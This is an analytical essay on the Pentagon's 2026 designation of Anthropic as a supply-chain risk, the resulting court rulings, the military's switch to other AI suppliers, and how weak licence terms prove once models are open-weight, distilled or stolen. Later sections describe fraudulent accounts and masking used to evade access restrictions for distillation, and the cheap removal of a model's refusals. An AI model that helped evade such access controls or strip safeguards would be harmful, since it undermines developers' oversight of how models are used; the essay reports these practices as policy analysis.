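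The evidence is also weaker than the majority's summary suggests. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the commercial version of Claude, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he didn't object to the overseas operation. Katsas and Rao seem to have given the Pentagon's judgement much more weight than Lin did. At the May hearing, they asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's decision at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

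Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That is a litigant's description, and some checks remain. Under U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, the agency's acquisition and information officers must jointly recommend using the power, and the secretary must find that it is necessary and that nothing milder would do. But those officers work for the secretary, and judges who defer to the secretary about the risk will probably also defer about the alternatives. The worry extends beyond Anthropic, because nearly all commercial software comes with some limit on use. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade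 group CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what might count as a risk. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, but its members also have to work with the rule.

### Free speech

Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. They also agreed that the government's response was harsh enough to count as retaliation if the advocacy caused it, but they disagreed about whether it did.

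The D.C. Circuit majority relied on timing. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had argued for safety limits since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when he rejected the term it wanted. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's references to "virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology", because the same post was mostly about access to Claude.

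Lin answered that the restrictions were just as old as the advocacy. The Pentagon had worked under them for two years without mentioning a supply-chain risk, and Hegseth first raised one after the dispute reached the press. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had chosen to "publicly spat with DoW" and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin also had to judge broader punishments, including a government-wide ban. Such a ban is hard to explain as protection for military systems because it covers agencies with no role in national security.

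Amodei's statement of February 26 both refused a contract term and publicly criticized the government, so timing can't show which of the two prompted the designation. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier is better evidence. He told Anthropic that it could avoid the designation by accepting the term, which suggests that the refusal mattered most to him. Michael's memo shows that the publicity mattered too. Under the test Lin applied, this mix of motives was enough for Anthropic to win unless the government proved that it would have done the same without the speech.

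The ultimatum helps the government answer the free speech claim but weakens its case under the statutes. If Anthropic could have escaped the designation by signing a contract, the Pentagon was probably using the designation to win a negotiation, since a signature wouldn't have stopped a company that intended to tamper with its model. In California the government tried to avoid this problem by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms wouldn't have spared Anthropic the designation, which undercut the claim that the dispute was only about contract terms.

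### Notice and a chance to reply

The Fifth Amendment normally entitles a company to some kind of hearing before the government labels it a danger and takes away its right to compete for contracts. Anthropic got no hearing. It knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual case against it only after suing. According to its brief, Anthropic received the determination on March 19, though Hegseth had signed it on March 3.

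Lin held that this violated due process. She thought the missing step would have made a difference, because Anthropic could have corrected Michael's belief that the company could disable Claude in the middle of an operation.

The D.C. Circuit majority was satisfied because the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly after the exclusion and then let it respond. Section 4713 usually requires notice first, but the secretary may delay it when "an urgent national security interest" calls for immediate action. The country was at war with Iran, which makes the urgency more plausible. But the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and expected Anthropic to keep supplying it meanwhile. A phase-out can be sensible even when a risk is real, because removing software overnight is also dangerous. Still, it is hard to see what the Pentagon would have lost by giving Anthropic a week to reply before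 the order.

In August, the same appeals court had been stricter with the Pentagon over another label. It ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese technology company, notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a "Chinese military company", because officials hadn't shown any particular urgency. Lin relied on that decision. The full court may have to explain why an American supplier should get less procedural protection than Hesai did.

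### What the designations cost

Before Lin's first order, defense contractors were reviewing their use of Claude, and many were looking for a way to drop it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defense agency. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the full penalties would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent.

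That estimate comes from Anthropic, and it assumes the ban on federal agencies and defense contractors doing business with the company would take full effect. The government pointed to press reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. But the injunction never covered the § 4713 designation, which stayed in force throughout. So the growth is some evidence that Anthropic can survive exclusion from Pentagon work, and that the more serious threat was Hegseth's attempt to make every military contractor choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

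The government's lawyers described a much smaller penalty in court than Hegseth had announced. According to Wiley's summary, they said that contractors could go on using Claude for commercial work and for other agencies. The § 3252 designation wouldn't even stop a contractor from using an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a military system. But few customers would have read this in the court transcript, and several law firms had already advised clients to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. An order can therefore do a supplier a lot of damage before a judge blocks it, even if the secretary had no power to give it.

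### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act can instead force a company to supply the government. Congress passed it in 1950, the first year of the Korean War, and must renew most of it periodically. The president can require a firm to accept contracts needed for national defense and to perform them ahead of its other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The government pays for what it orders, and deliberately disobeying is a crime.

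The Pentagon routinely uses the priority power to move its orders up a manufacturer's queue, and in 2020 Trump invoked it to make General Motors give priority to ventilators. The Pentagon already had Claude, so Hegseth did not need faster delivery. He wanted Anthropic to give up two contract terms, and he might later have wanted a model that refused fewer requests.

Lawyers have good reason to doubt that the government could use the Act to remove the terms, though neither Anthropic nor the government could be sure of winning. The Act covers which orders come first, but does not clearly let the president dictate every condition of sale. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic has never offered a model without a usage policy, so it could call the policy a regular term. The government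 could reply that Anthropic negotiates a special policy for military customers, and that the Commerce Department can rewrite its own rules. It could also try the allocation power, which is broader, though presidents have rarely used it in recent decades.

Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder. The same rules let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic has never trained a model for lethal autonomous warfare. The government could answer that Anthropic already makes special versions for national security customers, so making another would be the same service. The General Motors order is a weak precedent for forced retraining, because GM had already started work on ventilators. The Act also excludes employment contracts, so the president couldn't use it to make a particular engineer do the training. If a model's safeguards count as the developer's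 expression, as FIRE and its allies argued, an order to remove them might also be compelled speech.

Hegseth chose the designation instead, so this dispute never tested these arguments. A president would have trouble going beyond what a statute allows. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power.

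Raising the Act also hurt the government in court. Lin noted that days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had suggested an order under the Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security.

### A lawful-use clause in every contract

A government can avoid most of these legal problems by announcing its terms in advance and applying them to everyone. Hegseth's January memorandum did this for the Pentagon. In March 2026 GSA drafted a similar clause for civilian contracts, requiring AI suppliers to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful purpose. A final version may or may not have taken effect, and a draft binds a supplier only once the agency puts it into that supplier's contract.

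A clause like this is easier to defend than a designation. The government can use it without calling anyone an adversary or singling out a critic, and Lin herself accepted that the Pentagon can choose its vendors. The supplier loses only the sales it turns down. But if every agency adopted the clause, a company that objected to one military use would have to give up all federal sales, including those to the tax office and the national parks.

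Because permission would be "irrevocable", a supplier that later discovered a use it found intolerable couldn't withdraw permission, though it might still decline to sell the next version. Permission also doesn't change what a developer has trained its model to refuse, so an agency that wanted different behaviour would need a further term about the model itself.

### China's duty to assist

Chinese law puts a general duty on companies to help the intelligence agencies. American law does not, though it can compel communications companies to hand over data. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help directly. People who obstruct the work can face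 up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

The duty covers only intelligence work, which makes it narrower than many summaries suggest. It wouldn't by itself oblige a company to build a targeting system for the army, but China's defense mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian resources in an emergency. The duty's wording is vague about how much help an agency can ask for.

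A Chinese developer can publish a usage policy, but it couldn't count on the policy to keep out the Ministry of State Security. The developer would also have little prospect of challenging a government demand in court, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Anthropic won an injunction 17 days after it sued and got the Pentagon's four-page memo onto a public docket. If a Chinese company refused a similar request, the public would probably never hear about it.

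## How quickly a government can change suppliers

How much a developer can demand from a military customer depends on what each loses if they stop working together. The customer has to use the next best model and accept the difference in quality for as long as switching takes. It also has to pay for rebuilding software connections, repeating security reviews and retraining staff. The developer loses the contract and faces any penalty the government imposes. A developer whose model is much better than the alternatives and hard to remove can insist on limits that a developer with an ordinary model can't.

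### What each side stood to lose

The contract gave the Pentagon little power over Anthropic. It was worth up to $200 million, or about $100 million a year. Axios put the company's annual revenue at $14 billion at the time, so losing the contract would have cost Anthropic less than 1 percent of its sales.

The penalty was a far bigger threat. Anthropic had told the courts it could lose billions in 2026, and insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) estimated the loss at tens of billions over the coming years, counting direct and indirect contracts. These are rough guesses, and Anthropic had a reason to guess high. But even a loss of $2 billion would equal twenty years of the contract at its maximum annual value. In February a senior Pentagon official told Axios that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" and that Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our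 hand". A buyer that expects a difficult switch has good reason to threaten a penalty, because the supplier may give in and the buyer then won't have to switch.

The Pentagon had a lot to lose too. Claude was the only model on its classified networks, and the same insiders thought ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok might need months to come close to it for warfare. According to Ma, Michael recalled that his warning to Hegseth about depending on one company was a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leadership.

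However, the Pentagon held its own copies of Claude, and Anthropic couldn't turn them off. A developer that hosts its model can cut off a customer's access, so the customer has to rely on any weaker replacement from the first day. The Pentagon could keep running Claude until each replacement was ready, so during the switch it mainly risked missing newer versions. Amodei had also offered to help with the transition. According to El Venezolano Houston, President Trump still threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't cooperate during the phase-out. This suggests that he thought the government would need the company's help.

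### Claude in the Iran campaign

When Trump banned Anthropic's technology, he wrote in a post quoted by ExecutiveGov, "We don't need it, we don't want it." He allowed six months for the phase-out. The US attacked Iran that weekend, and two sources told CBS News that the military had used Claude in the attack and was still using it (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*).

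Better evidence came from two statements in March. Abiri cites a March 12 interview in which Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, confirmed that his company was still using Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on March 17 that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations.

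Abiri writes that Claude was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove. That was true for the first weeks, but it doesn't mean the military couldn't have fought without Claude, since any commander would hesitate to change targeting software in the middle of a campaign, even with a good substitute. Others decided against Claude sooner. On March 20 a Marine Corps colonel said the Corps wouldn't use it in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. McNamee reports that some defense technology companies had already dropped it.

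### Why switching takes months

A Pentagon order in early March gave the US military 180 days to remove Anthropic's AI from all its systems, including those for nuclear command, missile defense and cyber operations, according to The Defense Post's *Pentagon Memo Sets 180-Day Countdown to Pull Anthropic AI From Military Systems*. Contractors had the same 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their Pentagon work, Okaz reported.

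Much of the delay comes from work that is necessary however good the new model is. Engineers have to disconnect the old model from each piece of software separately, and the replacement has to pass security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. One specialist told Scientific American that software changes inside the Pentagon can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Users also have to adjust, because each model makes characteristic mistakes, and people who have learned to spot Claude's may miss a different model's.

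Some Pentagon staff and contractors didn't want to switch from Claude. In March, they told Reuters that they thought it was better than the alternatives. Some were delaying the switch, and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended, according to the version of the story in Air Force Times (2026). A longer version on the radio station WDEZ's site quotes a contractor who said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Another contractor expected that recertifying systems built on Claude could take months.

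Users inside the department told Capacity, a trade publication, that replacing Claude across existing work could take up to 18 months, but Michael was "pretty confident" of finishing within the six months Trump had set. On the same day as Stanley's more cautious remarks, Michael said the Pentagon had already deployed OpenAI's models and would add Gemini next. He expected "minimal" disruption because work done with different models looked very similar, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*.

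Michael's public confidence is hard to reconcile with his earlier private alarm about relying on one supplier. He may have learned more in the meantime, but he also had an interest in sounding relaxed, because a customer that admits it can't easily switch suppliers weakens its bargaining position. Anthropic's admirers had an incentive to make switching sound difficult.

### The migration

The agreements of May 1 gave the Pentagon its new suppliers for classified work. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven companies, and Oracle brought the total to eight. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were the three developers besides Anthropic from the 2025 awards, and the rest offered open-weight models or cloud services.

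In early June, after signing the agreements, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified workloads had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael also said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago".

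The Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work in about six and a half months, narrowly missing the 180-day deadline at the start of September. Michael's forecast was much closer than the 18-month one, but the 18-month forecast also covered software development and internal automation, while his figure covers only classified systems. He didn't say whether he was counting users, programs or requests. If he was counting programs, a few difficult ones could account for much of the remaining effort. Still, Maven was probably the hardest system to change during a war, and by his account it was among the first to finish.

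### What officials said of the replacements

Michael told reporters in September that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He offered no test results, and because he had written the memo calling Anthropic a threat, he was unlikely to call the change a failure. He may also have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude, since the Pentagon had little reason to certify new versions of a model it was removing. If so, his comparison is a poor guide to which company builds the better model. It is still relevant to bargaining, because a supplier's lead over its rivals shrinks if the customer stops taking its upgrades.

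Officials who used GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform, were more divided. One told Vincent that staff could no longer bring in a piece of work without running it through AI at least once. Another paid for Claude privately and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. This official couldn't connect other software to GenAI.mil, build agents there or use it inside email.

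Taken literally, that is a twelvefold difference, but the official mostly blamed the missing connections. (The complaint about agents may apply only to some users, since Pentagon trainers were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them in July.) If government systems slow people down that much, replacing Claude with a slightly worse model matters less than the company's admirers feared. A department that switched to a second-best model but gave its staff better connections to it could easily gain more than it lost.

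### Google and Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is an earlier case of a company refusing military AI work. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and Google supplied software to help analyse drone footage. Thousands of Google employees protested. In June 2018 Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

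The work continued without Google. Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards and has been the project's main industry partner since, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The project produced the Maven Smart System, the platform through which the military later used Claude against Iran.

Google's policy lasted almost seven years, much longer than the government took to replace Google as a supplier. The company removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, five months before it accepted its Pentagon award. Gemini was then the first model on GenAI.mil, and by May 2026 Google had agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The policy had limited what Google's own engineers built, but it did little to slow military AI.

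The Pentagon didn't punish Google for leaving, and in 2022 it gave the company a share of a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Google had dropped a fairly small job that other firms could do, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep supplying a model the military already relied on, under terms the Pentagon no longer accepted. The amount of disruption probably explains part of the difference in treatment, and different leaders at the Pentagon explain some of it too.

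### Could developers hold out together?

If every leading developer had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon could not have switched to another leading supplier. It would also have struggled to punish them all, because declaring every frontier developer a supply-chain risk would leave it with no frontier models to buy. Developers that refuse together are therefore harder to replace, and each is likely to face a smaller penalty.

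It also gives each company a strong reason to stop refusing and accept the government's terms. The first to accept can win most of the classified work and the government's goodwill, while the companies still refusing lose bargaining power and may face the penalty anyway. A developer that expects a rival to give in will want to do so first. Businesses sometimes sustain cooperation because they can watch each other and respond when one cheats, but these contracts are partly secret, so a company can't easily check what its rivals have accepted.

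The Pentagon negotiated with each developer separately. By mid-February, the three besides Anthropic had conceded on unclassified systems, but a joint refusal still looked possible for classified work. Officials were confident that all three would accept "all lawful uses", but a source familiar with the talks told Axios that much was undecided. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) suggested that Altman's public support for Anthropic's red lines could complicate any effort to replace the company, but OpenAI soon made its own deal.

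OpenAI says it kept limits similar to Anthropic's through its contract and safety software, so whether it broke with Anthropic is partly a matter of interpretation. But the Pentagon got the lawful-use wording it had wanted from Anthropic, along with a second supplier for its classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal had much less effect. By May, Google and SpaceX had also accepted lawful use on those networks.

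### Antitrust law

A formal pact would also be legally risky. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have been hostile to rivals who jointly refuse to sell to a customer except on shared terms. The closest precedent is a 1990 Supreme Court case about lawyers whom Washington, D.C., paid to represent poor defendants, and who stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held the boycott illegal even though the customer was a government and the lawyers argued that better pay would help protect their clients' rights.

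AI developers who agreed to restrict military customers could argue that they weren't seeking more money. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi because the boycotters wanted political change. But those boycotters were mostly customers, while the developers would be competitors withholding the product they compete to sell. A safety motive might not protect them either, because in 1978 the Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public. None of these cases involved a limit on how a customer uses a product, so a court might weigh the pact's benefits against its harms before ruling it illegal. Even so, few company lawyers would recommend a pact, because the Justice Department enforces antitrust law and answers to the same president as the Pentagon, the customer being restricted.

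Developers have lawful ways to reach a similar result. Each can ban the same uses and announce the ban publicly, as long as they haven't agreed to do so together. Antitrust law also generally permits them to lobby Congress jointly for a statute, which would bind even the companies that don't want limits. Employees have more freedom than their employers to speak with people at other companies, which is one reason the open letter from Google and OpenAI staff was a useful tactic, although the staff could only ask management to hold firm.

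### What a refusal can still achieve

Anthropic had strong leverage when it refused, because it had the only model on classified networks and the military was about to go to war. Even so, the refusal delayed the Pentagon very little. The department never had to stop work, and within days it had a supplier that accepted lawful use. Moving existing work off Claude took months, during which Anthropic's two bans continued to apply, at least on paper, to whatever still ran on its model.

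Anthropic's refusal probably also improved the terms of OpenAI's Pentagon deal. OpenAI added language against domestic surveillance after a backlash, and critics could compare the deal with Anthropic's public limits. Without the dispute, few people outside the companies would have looked closely at the wording.

A developer can also regain bargaining power by building something nobody else has. On May 1, the day the Pentagon announced its new suppliers, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, but he called its Mythos model, known for its cyber abilities, "a separate national security moment". A week earlier, Trump had said the company was "shaping up". In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency could no longer use that model's successor. At the time, the intelligence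 alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand was warning that frontier AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defense. A contract with OpenAI didn't immediately make up for what those NSA offices had lost.

The next developer that refuses the Pentagon will probably have less leverage. Michael said in September that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", so the Pentagon might have added suppliers anyway, but the dispute gave it a deadline. It now has several companies' models cleared for secret work and staff who have been through a migration. The threat of a penalty is also more credible than it was in February, because the appeals court upheld the blacklisting on September 25 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

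## What licence terms achieve once a model is open or copied

A military that can't get acceptable terms from any supplier can download an open-weight model instead, although some developers of these models forbid military use in their licences. A state can also copy a closed model by training its own model on the closed model's answers or by stealing the weights. In each case, the developer's rules still formally apply, but it has almost no way to make a state follow them.

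### How an open-weight licence works

Meta's licence for its Llama models is a typical attempt to bind users. A user accepts it by clicking a button, or by using or distributing the model. The licence includes an acceptable use policy that lists forbidden uses. If a user breaks the policy, Meta may terminate the licence, and the user must delete the model. Disputes go to courts in California.

Many open-weight models come with no list of prohibited uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Only 21 percent referred to an acceptable use policy. About 61 percent used permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people do almost anything with the software.

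A developer that picks an open-source licence can't easily add a ban on military use. The Open Source Initiative, which approves these licences, rejects any that restrict the fields in which the software can be used. A developer can publish a separate use policy, but Chae and colleagues argue that the licence often overrides it, because Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use. The policy also needs the user's agreement, and US courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

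Even a well-drafted licence may have a weak legal basis. Open-source licences permit what copyright would otherwise forbid. But copyright requires a human author, and no court has settled whether a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, qualify for it. If they don't, someone who got the weights from a third party and never agreed to the licence may not need permission to use them.

### What the licences say about armed forces

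| Model | Licence | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta's own | Forbidden, with exceptions for the US government and some allies |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek's own | Forbidden "in any way" |
| DeepSeek-R1 and V3.2 (2025) | MIT | No restriction |
| Qwen, from Alibaba | Mostly Apache 2.0 | No restriction in the licence; Alibaba has a separate usage policy |

The Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped its ban within weeks of releasing V3, when it released its R1 reasoning model under the MIT licence. The research group Epoch AI lists V3 as restricted and V3.2 as unrestricted in its model database. Chae and colleagues' statement that DeepSeek applies its own restrictive licence to its main models therefore describes V3 better than its successors.

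Qwen models make up 19 percent of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied. Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen appears in neither the licences nor the model cards (the documents that describe each model on Hugging Face), so a user could download a model and read both without learning that the policy exists.

By late 2026 some Chinese developers were tightening their licences for commercial reasons. In November a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Llama's licence has long had a similar rule for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. These conditions help developers get paid, but a defense ministry can usually avoid a stricter licence by picking another model.

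### Why a state can ignore a licence

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the control that hosting provides. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private systems that nobody outside can monitor. Whoever holds the weights can also train away the model's refusals, which the House committees estimate would cost a few thousand dollars for one recent Chinese model.

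If Meta did learn that a foreign army was using Llama, terminating the licence would not stop the model from running on the army's computers, so Meta would have to sue. US law generally gives foreign states immunity from suit. Meta could argue that accepting a software licence falls under the exception for commercial activity, but a judge might decide that planning military operations does not. Even if Meta won, US law protects a foreign military's property from seizure. Meta could instead sue in the army's own country, but few courts, and least of all China's, would stop their country's armed forces from using a piece of software.

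A US developer has a better chance of a remedy against its own government, but probably only money. When the US government uses a copyrighted work without permission, the owner can sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims but can't get a court order to stop the use. The same rule applies when a contractor uses the work with the government's consent.

Most cases would never get that far, because armed forces classify what they run, and the model may no longer carry its original name. The House committees note that users can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

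Licences work better on companies with lawyers and assets in the developer's country. A US defense contractor takes a risk if it builds a product on a model whose licence forbids military work, because its customers and insurers may check the licence, and a developer such as Meta can sue it in California. A military that depends on such contractors has to take the licence seriously until it gets an exception or finds another model.

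### Chinese military use of open models

In the best-known early case, six Chinese researchers described in a June 2024 paper how they had adapted Meta's Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering military intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), according to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2024). They used the 13-billion-parameter version, which was small and nearly a year old. Publishing a paper doesn't show that any unit adopted the tool. Meta said any PLA use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it had no practical way to take the model back.

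Within days of the Reuters report in November, Meta allowed US agencies and defense contractors to use Llama for military work, which its policy had prohibited for them too. So the ban had probably hindered American contractors more than it had the PLA.

By 2025 the PLA had good Chinese models to choose from. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published that October, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Private companies, rather than state-owned ones, had won most of the contracts. Reuters reviewed some of the tenders and found a dozen that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, but couldn't verify all those Jamestown had seen (Taipei Times (2025)). The procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so dozens in six months is also a small number.

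Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have since described what the PLA wanted the models for. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024, mostly before DeepSeek became popular. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, followed in April 2026 with more recent examples:

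- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range that worked with DeepSeek and could perform "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
- In August 2025 another unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, answering questions, comparing images and analysing flight paths.
- Other requests called for DeepSeek in a system commanding groups of unmanned vehicles, and in "psychological attack" and propaganda.

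One of their examples also involves an American licence. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. "DeepSeek-70B" probably meant DeepSeek's well-known model of that size, a version of Llama retrained on R1's answers. Chae and colleagues note that such models remain subject to the original model's licence. If the laboratory did mean that model, Meta's ban on military use still applied to it, but there is no sign that the ban made any difference.

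The House committees' report added more procurement records in November 2026. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), these include an October 2024 notice seeking models from the Chinese developer Zhipu for a military office network, and a January 2026 request for servers for a command system. A July 10 notice for a cyber range uses the same two phrases as the Anhui request, so both notices may concern the same project. The committees didn't identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

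Procurement notices are good evidence of demand but weaker evidence of use, because they record what a unit hopes to buy. Jamestown Foundation also found doubts inside the Chinese military. Researchers at an artillery academy thought R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles and that the more compact V3 sometimes gave unstable tactical advice, such as overaggressive target assignments. The complaints were about performance and security. DeepSeek's earlier ban on military use doesn't seem to have been an obstacle, and DeepSeek could hardly have enforced it given China's laws on helping the state.

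### Copying a closed model by distillation

Keeping the weights private doesn't fully prevent copying, because a model can be distilled without them. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to a strong model, records its answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. If the strong model shows its reasoning, the other model can learn the steps as well as the result. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

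On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers and masking techniques to get around its regional restrictions and collect ChatGPT's outputs (Fox News). Google warned of similar attacks on Gemini the same day. On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude (Just Security). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have looked like ordinary busy customers.

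These accounts come from companies with an interest in the policy response. Anthropic also used its announcement to argue for US export controls on AI chips (Fudan University, 2026). Still, the accusations are specific, and others in Washington had reached a similar view. Mahmood (2026), testifying for the America First Policy Institute, cited a 2025 report in which a House committee said it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1.

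In July Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build its new model, Kimi K3. Moonshot denied it and credited its own innovations. The Decoder thought that K3's weak results on cyber tasks supported the accusation. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had found that K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. A copied model might well have gaps like this, but so might a model whose developer had worked harder on other skills, so the results are weak evidence of where K3's abilities came from.

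Chinese military researchers have distilled American models too, according to a Reuters investigation in July, carried by MyJoyOnline, that drew on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted help with sensitive military source code but couldn't trust an outside model with classified material. Its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model for use inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a social media monitoring tool.

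GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku are old, cheap models, so these papers don't show the PLA copying the best American AI. Some of the other examples, such as a project that shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, aren't cases of copying an American model. But hosting is mainly meant to keep developers in control of how their models are used, and the researchers in Beijing did get around that. OpenAI could have refused to help with a military task, but it had no control over the Chinese model that learned from its answers. Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude in China, told Reuters that distilled models may also lose the original's safeguards.

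A distilled model learns mainly the skills its trainers asked the original about, and usually stays weaker than the original. The copier also needs continued access to keep up with new versions, which gives a developer that hosts the model chances to detect the copier and ban its accounts. A military with a delivered copy could record as many answers as it liked without facing this kind of detection or ban, whatever its contract said.

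### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes the weights gets the entire model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up roughly one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A state could bribe an employee, or break into the network of the developer, its cloud partner or a customer with a copy. Each additional copy gives thieves another place to try.

A developer can do little to control a model once its weights have been copied, as Meta found in 2023. It had offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers, under a licence that barred commercial use. Within about a week, somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

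A usage policy does not bind someone who steals a model, because the thief never agreed to it. Criminal and trade-secret law still apply, but a state is unlikely to hand over its own spies for trial. The thief still needs enough chips to run the model, and gets only the version that was stolen. To keep up with the most advanced models, a state would have to steal again every few months from a developer that might have improved its security by then.

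### How far open models lag behind closed ones

A state that neither steals nor distils a closed model can wait for an open-weight model to catch up. The latest measurement of this lag, from December 3, 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. Raschka took the best open model's score and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had achieved 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

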